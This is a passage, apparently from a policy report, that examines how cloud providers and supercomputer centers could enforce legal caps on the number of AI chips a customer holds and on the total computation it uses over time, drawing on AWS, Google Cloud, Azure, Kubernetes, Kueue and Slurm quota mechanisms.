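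The limit has two defects as a cap on computing power, though. It counts every GPU as one, even though a GB300 has more than fifty times the total processing performance of the old T4 chips that Google also rents out. It also applies to projects rather than customers, and Google Cloud says of another of its services that use in one project generally doesn't reduce the quota available in another.

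Azure sets two limits for each subscription (its equivalent of an account) in each region, one on all vCPUs and one on the vCPUs of each machine family. A new machine has to fit within both. The defaults depend on the contract. Microsoft's *Quota operations guide* gives 350 processor cores for a company with an Enterprise Agreement and 20 for a pay-as-you-go customer. Azure also counts machines that the customer has switched off but not deleted, while AWS doesn't. For a concurrency cap, AWS's approach is fairer, since a stopped machine computes nothing, but the operator must then check each restart as a new request.

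### Shared clusters

Some operators rent out parts of a shared cluster, and many companies divide their own clusters between teams. Kubernetes, widely used open-source software for running programs across a group of machines, includes quotas for this purpose. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas*, an administrator can limit each namespace, a named partition of the cluster, to a set number of GPUs, such as four. Kubernetes rejects any request that would exceed a limit, and the error message identifies that limit. Finished programs don't count toward the limit, and adding machines to the cluster doesn't change it.

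These quotas have the same partial-start problem as a cap in the scheduler. Kubernetes may accept a large job's description and then refuse some of its "pods", the units in which it runs programs. Kueue, an add-on for Kubernetes, manages whole jobs instead. According to Kueue's *Admission*, Kueue reserves quota for the job, makes any further checks the administrator has set up, and only then lets the pods start. An operator could add the legal cap as one of these checks.

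Users can also easily get around a Kueue quota by accident. Verda, which rents out GPU clusters, tells customers that jobs without a certain label bypass Kueue entirely. The release notes for a 2026 version of Kueue mention a bug that let a user enlarge one type of job after Kueue had admitted it, so that the job ran more pods than its reserved quota covered. The developers fixed the bug by blocking this resizing. To enforce a legal cap, a provider has to check every way of getting more chips, including enlarging a running job.

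A customer that rents whole servers will often install and administer its own Kubernetes, so it can delete any quota set inside the cluster. The operator therefore has to apply the cap where it hands over servers, outside anything the customer controls. Quotas inside the cluster are useful when the operator runs the cluster itself. Even then, the operator should turn off sharing between customers, because Kueue lets groups of queues borrow each other's unused quota, which could take a customer above its cap.

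### What a legal cap would change

| System | The limit applies to | Where | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | An account | One region | vCPUs, by machine family |
| Google Cloud | A project | One region, with a further limit for all regions | GPUs, by model and in total |
| Azure | A subscription | One region | vCPUs, by machine family and in total |
| Kubernetes | A namespace | One cluster | GPUs and other resources |
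| Legal concurrency cap | A customer, with all its accounts | All the operator's regions | H100-equivalents |

Providers want customers to buy more, so it makes sense for commercial quotas to rise automatically with usage. A legal cap comes from a regulator, and a provider's sales staff should not be able to raise it. The simplest arrangement is to store the legal cap separately and always apply the lower of the two limits. With a legal cap of 1,000 chips, a customer with a commercial quota of 200 would notice no difference, while one with a quota of 5,000 would be held to 1,000 until the regulator approved more.

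The count also has to cover all of a customer's accounts, so the operator has to know who owns each one. It has to combine reserved, on-demand and spot machines, although AWS, Google Cloud and Azure all have separate quotas for spot. Counting in H100-equivalents is probably the easiest of these changes. The operator needs a table that converts each chip model to that unit, and quota software can already handle such weights. Google Cloud, for example, counts some disks double because it stores their data in two places.

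If regulators lower caps as algorithms improve, some customers would probably hold more chips than the new cap allows, so regulators would also need a rule for them. In Kubernetes, changing a quota doesn't affect programs that are already running. If an operator treated a legal cap this way, a customer holding 800 chips when the cap fell from 1,000 to 500 could keep all 800 until it gave them up. A deadline for getting down to the new cap would prevent this while giving the customer time to save its work.

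### One limit across many regions

Large providers divide their services into regions so that a failure in one doesn't bring down the others. This separation is a reason to keep quotas regional, but it makes a worldwide cap harder to enforce. Suppose the cap is 1,000 chips and a customer that holds 600 sends two requests at the same moment, one for 300 chips in Virginia and one for 300 in Ireland. The software in each region reads the total of 600, calculates 900 and approves. The customer now has 1,200 chips, although both regions followed the rule. A customer with no chips could deliberately request 1,000 in each of ten regions at once and end up with 10,000.

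*Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) addresses the same problem for network traffic. In its example, a provider with ten sites wants to limit a service to 100 megabits per second (Mbps) in total. If the provider allows 100 Mbps at each site, the service could use 1,000. If it allows 10 at each site, the total stays within the limit, but the service can use its full allowance only when its traffic is spread evenly across the sites.

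The operator can keep each customer's total in a central counter that every region checks. The software must read the total, compare it with the limit and add the new machines in one indivisible step. It then handles the requests from Virginia and Ireland one after the other, and the second fails because the total is already 900.

Borg shows how to keep such a counter running when machines fail. Each cell has five copies of its records, and one elected copy makes all the changes. If that copy fails, the others elect a replacement, usually in about 10 seconds and at most about a minute. Borg's copies serve only one cell. A worldwide counter would add a fraction of a second to each request because messages would have to cross oceans, but customers would hardly notice, since Borg already takes a median of 25 seconds to start a task.

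Network engineers have more reason to avoid a central counter, because they have to decide on each packet almost instantly. Torre, Chang and Wang, in *Distributed Rate Limiter*, a student project that rebuilt the 2007 system, write that distributed limits are useful when a central one is infeasible or too slow. A central limit on chip rentals seems to be neither. Its main weakness is that a region cut off from the counter can't safely approve new requests. Under a legal cap, the operator would have to refuse them until the connection returned, while machines already in use kept running.

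The operator can instead divide the allowance of 1,000 chips in advance, with 250 each for Virginia, Oregon, Ireland and Japan. Each region then approves requests from its own share without consulting the others, and the customer's total can't exceed 1,000. But Virginia would refuse a customer who holds no chips and requests 400 there, even though the law would allow the request.

Raghavan and colleagues measured the equivalent loss for network traffic. They placed web servers at ten sites across North America with a combined limit of 5 Mbps. When each site had a fixed tenth of that limit and demand moved to four of the sites, the other six shares went unused, so the service could get at most 2 Mbps.

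The operator can avoid most refusals by moving allowance between regions. To approve the 400 chips, it cuts Oregon's slice from 250 to 100 and raises Virginia's from 250 to 400. Oregon's software must record the cut before Virginia's adds the 150. If the message between them gets lost, the customer is temporarily short of 150 chips of allowance, but the total stays within the cap. If Virginia went first, the slices would briefly add up to 1,150, which is over the cap.

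The case is harder if the customer already holds 200 chips in each of Oregon, Ireland and Japan, which leaves each region only 50 to spare. Together with Virginia's 250, that makes exactly 400, so the operator can approve the request only if it can contact all three regions. If the link to Japan is down, Virginia can offer 350 at most. The operator can't move allowance the customer is using without taking machines away.

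With **periodic reconciliation**, each region approves requests based on its latest estimate of the total, and the regions exchange their counts at intervals. Raghavan and colleagues developed this approach for network traffic. Their limiters (the programs that enforce the limit at each site) measure local demand several times a second and send the measurements to a few others chosen at random, so that the information spreads through the whole group. One version with 490 limiters kept traffic close to a 50 Mbps limit, and the messages between limiters used less than 3% as much capacity as the limit. In the ten-site test, it delivered the full 5 Mbps after demand had moved, with occasional bursts above the limit.

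Those bursts are inherent to the method because, as Raghavan and colleagues point out, a distributed limiter can't be both perfectly accurate and perfectly responsive when each site learns of changes elsewhere with a delay. In *Fully Decentralized Emulation of Best-Effort and Processor Sharing Queues*, Stanojević and Shorten criticized existing methods of this kind for relying on rules of thumb and behaving unpredictably, and proposed two more predictable algorithms. Raghavan and colleagues also left deliberate attacks for later work, which is a serious gap for a legal cap because a customer trying to break it can choose when to send its requests.

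A short breach may do little harm. If the four regions reconcile every five minutes, a customer that times its requests well enough could get 1,000 chips in each and hold 3,000 too many for five minutes. At peak speed, those extra chips can perform about 9 × 10^20 FLOP in that time, less than a thousandth of the example allowance of 10^24 FLOP a month. But if the operator lets the customer keep them for 30 days, they can perform 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, unless a cumulative cap stops them first. Reconciliation is therefore only safe if the operator takes the excess machines back at once. Taking back a server interrupts the customer's work, whereas a network limiter can correct an error by dropping packets, which the sender's software will send again. The operator may be reluctant to interrupt a customer when its own software approved the request.

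Lost connections are also more troublesome for chips than for traffic. If all the limiters lost contact with one another, each could allow the full amount. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that each limiter lower its limit by an equal share for every other limiter it loses, down to its own fixed slice. With a cap of 1,000 chips and four regions, each region would end up allowing 250. But a customer who already held 700 chips in Virginia could then rent 250 in each of the other three regions, for a total of 1,450. For chips, the rule would have to divide only the unused part of the cap, here 300 chips, or 75 per region.

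| Method | Request for 400 in Virginia, nothing held elsewhere | Can the total exceed 1,000? | If a region loses contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central counter | Approved | No | No new approvals there |
| Fixed slices of 250 | Refused | No | Approvals continue up to 250 |
| Slices the operator can move | Approved after a transfer of 150 | No | Approvals continue up to the current slice |
| Periodic reconciliation | Approved | Yes, until the operator takes machines back | Depends on the fallback rule |

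The best design for a legal cap is probably a central counter combined with small regional slices. Each of the four regions could keep a slice of 50 chips and leave the other 800 with the central counter. Small customers could then rent chips even when the counter could not be reached. For the request in Virginia, the software would use the local 50 and take 350 from the center, leaving 450 for other regions. A customer who wanted all 1,000 chips in Virginia would have to wait for the operator to move the other three slices there, but a customer renting that many can usually wait a few seconds.

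## Limiting total computation over time

A customer who never holds more than 1,000 chips can still keep all 1,000 for years. A cumulative cap prevents this by giving the customer an allowance of computation and deducting from it for every second the customer holds a chip. When the allowance runs out, the operator refuses new work, slows the customer's machines or stops them.

In the running example of 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, the account starts with a billion chip-seconds, which a customer with 1,000 chips uses up in 11.6 days. The software that enforces the concurrency cap already keeps a count of the chips the customer holds. To keep the account, it also has to record when that count changes, multiply each count by how long it lasted, and subtract the result from the balance.

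Supercomputer centers already keep accounts like this. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), which the US Department of Energy funds, charges each job to a research project's allocation. According to NERSC's *QOSes and Charges*, the charge is the number of nodes (servers) multiplied by the number of hours, a factor for the job's priority class, and a factor for the type of machine. A job that takes 100 nodes for five hours at the standard rate is charged 500 node-hours, even if some of the nodes are idle.

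NERSC's charging factors would cause trouble in a legal cap. NERSC halves the charge for standard jobs on 128 or more GPU nodes (512 GPUs). After the first two hours, it charges a quarter of the normal rate for GPU jobs that it may interrupt. These discounts make sense for a research center that wants to encourage both kinds of use, but a cap that applied them would undercount computation. The discount for the largest jobs would halve the count for the jobs that a cap on training is meant to limit.

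### Three ways to renew the allowance

The simplest rule gives the customer a new allowance at the start of each 30-day period. Its weakness is the boundary between periods. A customer can use 10^24 FLOP in the last 11.6 days of one period and another 10^24 in the first 11.6 days of the next, which makes 2 × 10^24 in about 23 days. In general, if the allowance is B and the period is T, a customer can use up to

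B × (t/T rounded up, plus 1)

in an interval of length t. For any 30 days, that is 2B, or twice what the rule appears to allow.

A customer who joins on the 29th day of the month could get a full month's allowance to use in two days. The Laboratory Computing Resource Center (LCRC) at Argonne National Laboratory reduces the allocation of projects that start late. In its example, a late project gets 667 node-hours, a third of the quarterly maximum of 2,000.

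A rolling window removes the boundary between periods. At every moment, the operator keeps the customer's total use over the preceding T = 30 days below B = 10^24 FLOP. The most a customer can use in an interval of length t is B × (t/T rounded up), so no 30-day stretch can exceed B. The operator could store 720 hourly totals per customer and drop the oldest one every hour.

A customer who holds 1,000 chips from the first day uses up the allowance after 11.6 days and must wait until day 30, when the earliest use begins to drop out of the window. The customer can then hold 1,000 chips for another 11.6 days.

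The third rule refills the allowance continuously. The customer has a store of unused computation, which grows at a steady rate r until it reaches a maximum b. Network engineers call this a token bucket. Someone who starts with a full store can use at most

b + r·t

in an interval of length t, because there is nothing to spend except the store and whatever flows in. The operator needs to keep only two numbers per customer, the balance and the time of the last update.

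To keep every 30-day stretch within the example's 10^24 FLOP, the regulator has to choose the store b and the refill rate r so that b + r × 30 days equals 10^24. A store of 10^24 FLOP with a refill of 10^24 every 30 days, equal to 386 chips at peak speed, would allow 2 × 10^24 in 30 days, as much as fixed periods do. One choice is to split the allowance in half, with a store of 5 × 10^23 and a refill rate equal to 193 chips. A customer could then run 1,000 chips for about a week before the store was empty, and 193 chips from then on.

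| Rule | Most in any 30 days (FLOP) | Most in a year (FLOP) | After using everything, the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 30-day periods | 2 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | Waits for the next period |
| Rolling 30-day window | 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Waits until old use drops out |
| Refill, store of 10^24, 386 chips | 2 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | Continues with 386 chips |
| Refill, store of 5 × 10^23, 193 chips | 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^24 | Continues with 193 chips |

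These figures assume that the concurrency cap of 1,000 chips also applies. The choice between the rolling window and the stricter refill depends on the customer. A business that needs 300 chips all the time stays within the rolling window but not the refill, which gives it only 193 once its stored allowance runs out. A business with occasional peaks may prefer the refill, because the refill never forces it to shut down completely. For a default cap on customers nobody has examined, the rolling window is probably better, since it gives steady users twice as much computation for the same limit on any 30-day period.

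### The patient customer

None of these rules limits total computation for long, because a training run can pause when the allowance runs out and resume when it is renewed. Under the rolling window, a customer who does this with 1,000 chips passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on day 282. A periodic cap therefore limits only how fast a customer can accumulate computation, and limiting the total requires an allowance that is never renewed.

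A lifetime cap of 10^24 FLOP per customer would be very restrictive. A company that runs a modest service on 50 chips would reach it in about 231 days, and would then have to close the service or leave the provider. The cap would have to cover only the computation that goes into one model or one project, so that ordinary use of finished models didn't count.

Publicly funded computing centers track use by project, but reviewers have approved those projects. Cloud customers create their own projects, so if each project had a separate allowance, a customer could get unlimited compute by creating new ones. Tracking lifetime compute by project would therefore work only for projects that a regulator or the operator had examined, and someone would have to check that the chip time charged to other accounts was not for the same project.

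Adding a longer window is an easier fix. The operator could cap each customer at, for example, 10^24 FLOP in any 30 days and 4 × 10^24 FLOP in any 365 days. The yearly cap would limit a customer to an average of 127 chips. A customer could still evade it by spreading a run over several years, but few developers would want to build a model that slowly. The operator would only need to keep more records.

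It also matters whether customers may save up unused allowance. The refilling rule prevents this with its maximum store b. The Department of Energy uses a cruder method for its supercomputers. According to its Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that has used less than 10% of its allocation by 1 November 2026 loses a quarter of the unused balance, and one that has used less than 25% by 1 March 2027 loses half. The department wants to avoid idle machines followed by a rush at the end of the year. A regulator would want the same rule because a customer could otherwise save up a year's allowance and use it to train a model in one month.

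### How Slurm keeps the account

Many supercomputers run Slurm, open-source software that queues jobs and assigns them to machines. According to SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, the documentation of the company that develops it, an administrator can set separate limits on three quantities for a user or a group:

- the chips that running jobs hold now
- the chip-minutes that jobs have used so far
- the chip-minutes that running jobs could still use before their time limits

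A single Slurm installation can enforce both a concurrency cap, which limits the chips a group holds at once, and a cumulative cap, which limits the chip-minutes it uses. When a group reaches the concurrency cap, its new jobs wait until others finish. When it reaches the cumulative cap, Slurm kills its running jobs and starts no new ones.

The third limit caps how much computation a project can have scheduled at one time. On Berzelius, a GPU system at Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre (NSC), a project can't have more than its monthly allocation of GPU-hours scheduled at once, according to NSC's *Scheduling policy and limits*. Further jobs wait until the project is under the limit again. By itself, this doesn't cap the month's total, because finished jobs no longer count toward the limit.

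Slurm can also avoid killing jobs by checking, before it starts them, whether the group has enough chip-hours left. Suppose a group has 20,000 chip-hours left and submits a job for 1,000 chips with a time limit of 24 hours. By default, Slurm starts the job because the group has some chip-hours left, then kills it after 20 hours. With the "safe" option, Slurm starts the job only if the group has the full 24,000 chip-hours. The job can start if the user lowers its time limit to 20 hours. SchedMD adds that a job started this way can finish even if the administrator lowers the group's limit in the meantime.

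In Slurm, an administrator can reset recorded use at regular intervals, which gives fixed periods, or let it decay with a chosen half-life. The second method behaves much like a refilling allowance. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP and a half-life of 30 days, a new customer with 1,000 chips would hit the limit after about 13.5 days, having used 1.16 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and could then keep about 267 chips running indefinitely. The arithmetic is harder to follow than a rolling window's, and customers would probably find it hard to predict when they will run out.

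These Slurm limits have two gaps that would matter a great deal for a legal cap. Slurm doesn't enforce them unless the administrator turns enforcement on, and a limit on a particular GPU model doesn't apply when a user requests a GPU without naming the model. In an example from SchedMD's documentation, a user with a limit of one Tesla GPU can get two by leaving out the word "tesla". Recorded use can also miss these GPUs if the administrator tracks only named models. An operator under a legal cap should therefore count the chips it allocates, regardless of how the customer requested them.

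### What supercomputer centers do when an allocation runs out

ALCC, one of the Department of Energy's programs for awarding computer time, lets a project request at most 300,000 of the 1.25 million GPU node-hours available on NERSC's Perlmutter machine, according to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap*. Each node has four Nvidia A100 chips, so the maximum is about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP at peak speed, slightly more than one month's allowance under the example cap. On Frontier, the program's largest machine, a project can request up to 2 million of 20 million node-hours.

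The rules for projects that use up their allocation are mostly lenient. NERSC lets them keep running jobs in a free, lowest-priority "overrun" class, where other work can interrupt a job after two hours. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) keeps large jobs (at least 20% of the machine) in the regular queues until the project has used 125% of its allocation, provided the project is in the first 11 months of its year. The project's other jobs go to low-priority queues. According to Jefferson Lab's *Allocations & fair share*, the laboratory doesn't use Slurm to enforce its allocations. Instead, it lowers an exhausted project's priority so far that its jobs run almost only when nobody else is waiting.

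Older policies show the same range. According to its *Best Practices 2021* (2021), the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) didn't disable projects for overuse. It lowered their priority slightly when they had used between 100% and 125% of their allocation. Above 125%, it lowered their priority further and limited them to one running job. The Maryland Advanced Research Computing Center (MARCC) was stricter and cut off groups that had used their quarterly share. Under the motto "An allocation is a flow, not a stock," it began recharging allocations in 2020.

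These centers allocate time to share a scarce machine fairly, so it makes sense for them to give time that would otherwise go unused to projects that have already used up their share. A legal cap would have to count that time, just as it would have to count low-priority jobs in Google's Borg. The centers routinely track chip time for thousands of users, but few have experience with a limit that actually stops people from using more.

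### Slow metering

An account is only as good as its latest update. If the operator notices late that a customer has run out, the customer keeps computing in the meantime. The most that can go over the limit is

overshoot = chips held × peak speed of one chip × delay

With 1,000 chips and a delay of one day (86,400 seconds), the customer would overshoot by 1,000 × 10^15 × 86,400, or about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 8.6% of the example allowance. Without the concurrency cap, a customer using 100,000 chips would overshoot by about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a day, more than eight times the allowance.

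Delays of this size are normal. NERSC finalizes the previous day's accounts early each morning and only then restricts projects with negative balances. Commercial clouds offer budgets that track customers' spending, but these can be slower and mostly don't limit use.

Azure budgets only send messages. Microsoft writes in its budget *Tutorial* that "your consumption isn't stopped" when the customer passes a threshold. Cost data takes 8 to 24 hours to arrive, Azure compares it with the budget every 24 hours, and the email normally follows within an hour. In the worst case, customers would learn that they had crossed a threshold roughly 49 hours later.

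Amazon's main budgeting tool, AWS Budgets, updates up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours after the previous update. AWS warns that costs can pass the threshold before the customer gets a notice, because billing lags behind use. According to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*, customers can attach automatic actions to a budget that block a user from starting new machines or stop particular machines that are already running. Many customers let AWS adjust the number of their machines automatically, and AWS notes that this feature restarts or replaces any machine that a budget action has stopped, unless a second action removes the feature's permission to do so.

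In July 2026, Google Cloud opened a public preview of spend caps, which block use when a project reaches its monthly spending limit. Nambi (2026) writes in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that caps on AI services take effect within minutes, while ordinary billing data can take hours. Google can act this quickly because it estimates costs from list prices, without waiting for discounts and credits.

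The caps would still do little to limit a large training run. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services, and each needs its own budget in each project. The caps block new requests but don't stop persistent resources such as compute, so a rented server would keep running. Customers can lift a cap themselves, and moving the project to another billing account also lifts it. The caps reset on the first of each month, so they have the boundary problem of fixed periods.

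| System | Delay | Overshoot with 1,000 chips (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud spend caps, assuming five minutes | 5 minutes | 3 × 10^20 |
| AWS Budgets | 12 hours, plus any billing lag | 4.3 × 10^22 or more |
| NERSC balances | About a day | 8.6 × 10^22 |
| Azure budgets | Up to about 49 hours | 1.8 × 10^23 |

A cumulative cap on computation can avoid these delays, which come largely from billing. A bill depends on prices, discounts, credits and taxes, but the cap depends only on how many chips the customer holds and for how long. Once the operator approves a request, its software can calculate when the customer will reach the cap. For example, a customer with 1,000 chips and 2 × 10^23 FLOP left will reach it in 2.3 days if the number of chips stays the same. If a region loses contact with the central count for an hour, this adds an error of at most 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP per 1,000 chips.

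The operator can remove the overshoot entirely by charging in advance. Slurm's "safe" option does this for jobs with a time limit, but cloud customers often rent machines without saying when they will return them. Amazon Braket, an AWS service that rents out quantum computers, deducts the estimated cost of a task from a prepaid balance when the customer submits it, according to *Amazon Braket Introduces Spending Limits for Quantum Processing Units* by Trenev, Dwivedi and Mohammad. Braket rejects tasks that cost more than the remaining balance, and returns the unused part if a task ends early or the customer cancels it before it runs.

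For accelerators, the operator could deduct the next 24 hours of computation from each customer's account and renew the deduction daily. With 1,000 chips, each renewal deducts 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. After eleven renewals, the account has enough left for about 14 hours, so the operator can then tell the customer exactly when the machines will stop. If the customer gives the chips back early, the operator returns the unused computation to the account.

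### Running out in the middle of a run

A sudden stop does limited damage to training. Something often breaks when thousands of chips are running, so training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and the other data it needs to continue. Under ALCF's *Refund Policy*, the center typically refunds at most four hours of running time when one of its own faults interrupts a job, because it expects every program to save its work regularly. A customer with 1,000 chips who saves every four hours would lose at most 4,000 chip-hours, or 1.4% of the example allowance.

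Some warning is still worthwhile, so that the customer can save its work at the last moment and lose nothing. Most billing budgets warn at a percentage of the limit, such as 80%, which gives a customer with 1,000 chips 2.3 days' notice and one with 400 chips almost six. Basing the warning on time remaining treats customers more evenly. AWS uses time remaining in a new spend limit that it has released to a small number of customers. Customers can choose to have AWS stop launching new machines about seven days before they would reach the limit, pause idle machines at about five days and pause the most expensive ones at about four. At the limit, AWS stops everything in the project.

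Parts of that design would be too destructive for a legal cap. AWS copies a machine's disks before it ends the rental, but training progress since the last checkpoint is lost because it was never written to disk. If the expensive items include reserved capacity for a model that the customer has adapted, AWS deletes the adapted model's parameters, and the customer has to train it again. AWS also permanently deletes a paused project's data if the customer does nothing for 90 days. A customer can accept such terms when agreeing to a spending limit, but a regulator would have trouble justifying them as the penalty for computing too much, so the operator should stop the chips and keep the stored data.

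A surviving checkpoint also lets the customer resume the run, so the cap only slows a forbidden run unless the operator reviews how the customer used the chips. Under the rolling window, a customer who used the whole allowance in 11.6 days would have to wait 18.4 days, which gives the operator time to ask what the chips were for. If the answers are satisfactory, the customer can apply for a higher cap. Otherwise, the operator can report the matter before the run continues.

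Stopping a service that people are using is more serious than pausing training. A hospital that reads scans with an AI model can't pause and resume 18 days later. Microsoft's *Manage costs with budgets* describes a setup customers can build that stops machines they have marked "Optional" at 80% of the budget and the rest at 100%. An operator could use similar labels, but a customer who wanted to keep training would label its training machines as essential.

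A small guaranteed minimum avoids having to trust the labels. If every customer could keep 20 H100-equivalents after reaching the cap, those chips could perform at most 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP over the remaining 18.4 days, about 3% of the allowance, even if the customer used them all for training. The operator could subtract this amount from the allowance in advance to keep the total at 10^24. Twenty chips would keep many small services running. When setting the cap, the regulator should ask about uses such as hospital networks and emergency services, so that those needing more than 20 chips get a higher cap before they reach the limit.

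Demand can also rise without warning, for example during a disaster. Supercomputer centers handle exceptions by request. According to NERSC's *Managing Your Allocation and Your Users*, project leaders get an email when their balance goes negative and can then request more computing time. Under a legal cap, the operator could grant an extension of a few days, report it to the regulator and deduct it from the customer's later allowance. A three-day extension on 1,000 chips would allow about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of a month's allowance, so the rules would also have to limit how often a customer could get one.

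## How reserved, on-demand and spot capacity count

Both caps depend on a count of the chips a customer holds, but customers hold chips on different terms. One customer might rent a server for an afternoon, another might book 500 chips for next month, and a third might agree to pay for 5,000 chips for three years whether or not it uses them. The operator has to add these together, and the regulator has to decide how to count chips that a customer has reserved but isn't using.

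### The terms on which customers rent

With on-demand rental, the customer requests a server, pays for the time they keep it and returns it whenever they want. The provider doesn't guarantee that a server will be available.

Spot machines are spare capacity that a provider may take back. They are much cheaper, with discounts of up to 91% at Google Cloud. AWS gives two minutes' warning before it reclaims one, according to its *Spot Instance interruption notices*. Google also offers an intermediate option, Flex-start, in which the customer waits until chips are free and then keeps them for up to seven days without losing them to another customer.

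For customers who need certainty, AWS offers capacity reservations, which set aside a fixed number of servers at the on-demand price from the day the reservation begins. In an example from AWS's *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing*, a customer who reserves 20 servers and runs 15 pays for 15 running servers and 5 unused ones.

Capacity Blocks are AWS's short reservations for AI work. A customer can book up to 64 servers as much as eight weeks ahead, for 1 to 14 days or for up to 26 whole weeks, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. The customer pays in advance and can't cancel. AWS places the servers close together on a fast network, which suits training well.

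The longest commitments run for years. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, began asking smaller customers at the end of 2025 to commit for at least three years, up from one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* (April 2026). But some long commitments, such as AWS's Savings Plans, give a discount without reserving any machines, according to AWS's *Reserve compute capacity with EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations*. A cap should ignore such agreements and count the machines when the customer starts them.

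| Type of rental | What the provider promises | Length | What the customer pays for | Can the provider take the chips back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand | Chips, if some are free | As long as the customer wants | Time held | Not normally |
| Spot | Spare chips, if there are any | Until either side ends it | Time held, at a discount | Yes, at short notice |
| Flex-start (Google) | Chips, once they become free | Up to 7 days | Time held, often at a discount | Not before the time is up |
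| Capacity reservation (AWS) | A set number of servers | As long as the customer wants | The whole reservation, used or not | Not normally |
| Capacity Block (AWS) | A set number of servers on set dates | 1 day to 26 weeks | The whole block, in advance | Not before the end date |
| Multi-year contract | An agreed amount of capacity | Often one to three years | The whole commitment, used or not | Depends on the contract |
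| Service sold by the token | Output from a model | Each request | Tokens | The customer holds no chips |

### Why separate quotas add up

AWS has separate quotas for spot and on-demand machines, and Alibaba Cloud sets separate GPU limits for subscription, pay-as-you-go and spot machines. Capacity Blocks are outside both of AWS's limits. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, servers in a block don't count against the on-demand limit, but all the accounts in one AWS Organization (a group of accounts under common management) can together reserve at most 256 servers for any one date. With eight GPUs per server, that is 2,048 GPUs.

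If an operator with this system set both its on-demand and its spot limit at the example cap of 1,000 H100s and left the rule for blocks unchanged, a customer could hold 1,000 chips on demand, 1,000 on spot terms and 2,048 in blocks. Running all 4,048 chips at peak speed, the customer would pass 10^24 FLOP in less than three days. If the blocks contained B200s, they alone would provide as much computing power as about 4,650 H100s.

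Google's system has similar gaps. Spot and Flex-start machines draw on a "preemptible" quota, or on the standard one if the project has no preemptible quota, according to Google Cloud's *Compute Engine instances provisioning models*. For some large reservations, Google raises the customer's quota automatically when the reservation starts. GPUs booked by calendar for up to 90 days need no quota. Google limits each such booking to 80 virtual machines, or 640 chips at eight per machine. Over 90 days, 640 H100s could perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and they would pass the example monthly allowance on day 19.

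These exemptions make commercial sense, since the provider has already set the chips aside and wants the customer to use them. Under a legal cap, the operator has to check the customer's combined total both when the customer books and when machines start. Suppose a customer under a cap of 1,000 chips holds 600 H100s on demand and asks for a block of 64 servers, or 512 chips, starting in six weeks. The on-demand machines have no end date, so the software has to assume that the customer will still hold them on the start date, for a total of 1,112 chips. The operator could refuse the block, or sell it on condition that the customer gives up 112 chips by then. If the operator waited until the start date to check, the customer would already have paid for a block it couldn't fully use.

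The cumulative cap needs the same check. A block of 512 H100s running at peak speed uses up the 30-day allowance in 22.6 days, so the longest such block that fits is three weeks. A 26-week block would cost about $11.6 million, paid in advance, at the August 2026 US rates in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, but the customer would have to stop computing on day 23 under the cap.

Services sold by the token are easier to leave out of the count, because the buyer never controls a chip. If a developer rents 800 chips and sells answers to 10,000 businesses, the chips already count against the developer, and counting them against the businesses too would be double counting. But many managed services start servers on the customer's behalf. AWS lists its machine learning service, SageMaker AI, and its job-running service, AWS Batch, among the services whose servers can run inside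 a customer's reservation. Those servers should count against the customer, and so should the chips in a service that adapts a model to the customer's data.

One argument for counting tokens is that a developer can buy a strong model's answers in bulk and use them to train its own model. For a model with 405 billion parameters, a billion tokens a day takes about 94 H100s running at 10% of their peak speed. The operator could convert tokens to compute only if it knew the model's size, which many developers keep secret. Watching for unusually large token purchases seems more practical than counting every buyer's usage in FLOP.

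### Charging for idle reserved chips

Usage of reserved chips also depends on whether the provider counts them at peak speed or measures the operations they perform. A customer who reserves 1,000 H100s for 30 days and averages 35% of their peak speed would reach the cap after 11.6 days if the provider counts at peak speed, but would stay under it if the provider measures operations.

An average of 35% could come from two different kinds of customer, though. One runs its servers day and night on software that reaches 35% of peak speed. The other runs its servers 35% of the time, perhaps during office hours, and leaves its reserved chips idle otherwise. The operator can tell them apart without measuring the chips, because its own software starts and stops the servers. It can therefore count servers against the cap at peak speed only while they are running.

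| Charging rule | Servers always on, at 35% of peak speed | Servers on 35% of the time, at 40% of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Possession: all reserved time, at peak speed | Stops after 11.6 days | Stops after 11.6 days |
| Running time, at peak speed | Stops after 11.6 days | Uses 9.1 × 10^23 FLOP, under the cap |
| Measured operations | Uses 9.1 × 10^23 FLOP, under the cap | Uses 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, under the cap |

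The simplest rule is to count chips against the cap for as long as a customer holds them, even if the chips sit idle. The operator can calculate the total when the customer books, and the customer can't reduce it by any trick. The rule also discourages hoarding. It is most unfair to customers who keep chips in reserve for emergencies. A company with 400 backup chips in a second region would use up its monthly allowance on day 29 without computing anything.

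Counting measured use is fairest to customers with slow software, but it is also the easiest rule to game. The operator would have to estimate utilization from outside the customer's programs, and a customer who wanted to train more than the cap allows would try to keep the readings low. Errors also matter more under this rule, because an overestimate takes computing time from an honest customer and an underestimate gives a dishonest one extra training compute.

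Running time is nearly as simple to count as possession and about as hard to game, since a customer can't compute on a reserved server without asking the operator to start it. The records already exist at AWS, which bills by the second and separates used from unused capacity on its bills for reservations. In AWS's pricing example, a customer books four servers for 48 hours and shuts them down an hour early, so it reserves 192 server-hours and uses 188. Customers with slow software would still lose part of their allowance, as they would if possession counted, but they could apply for a higher cap, and the operator wouldn't have to trust readings that customers can influence.

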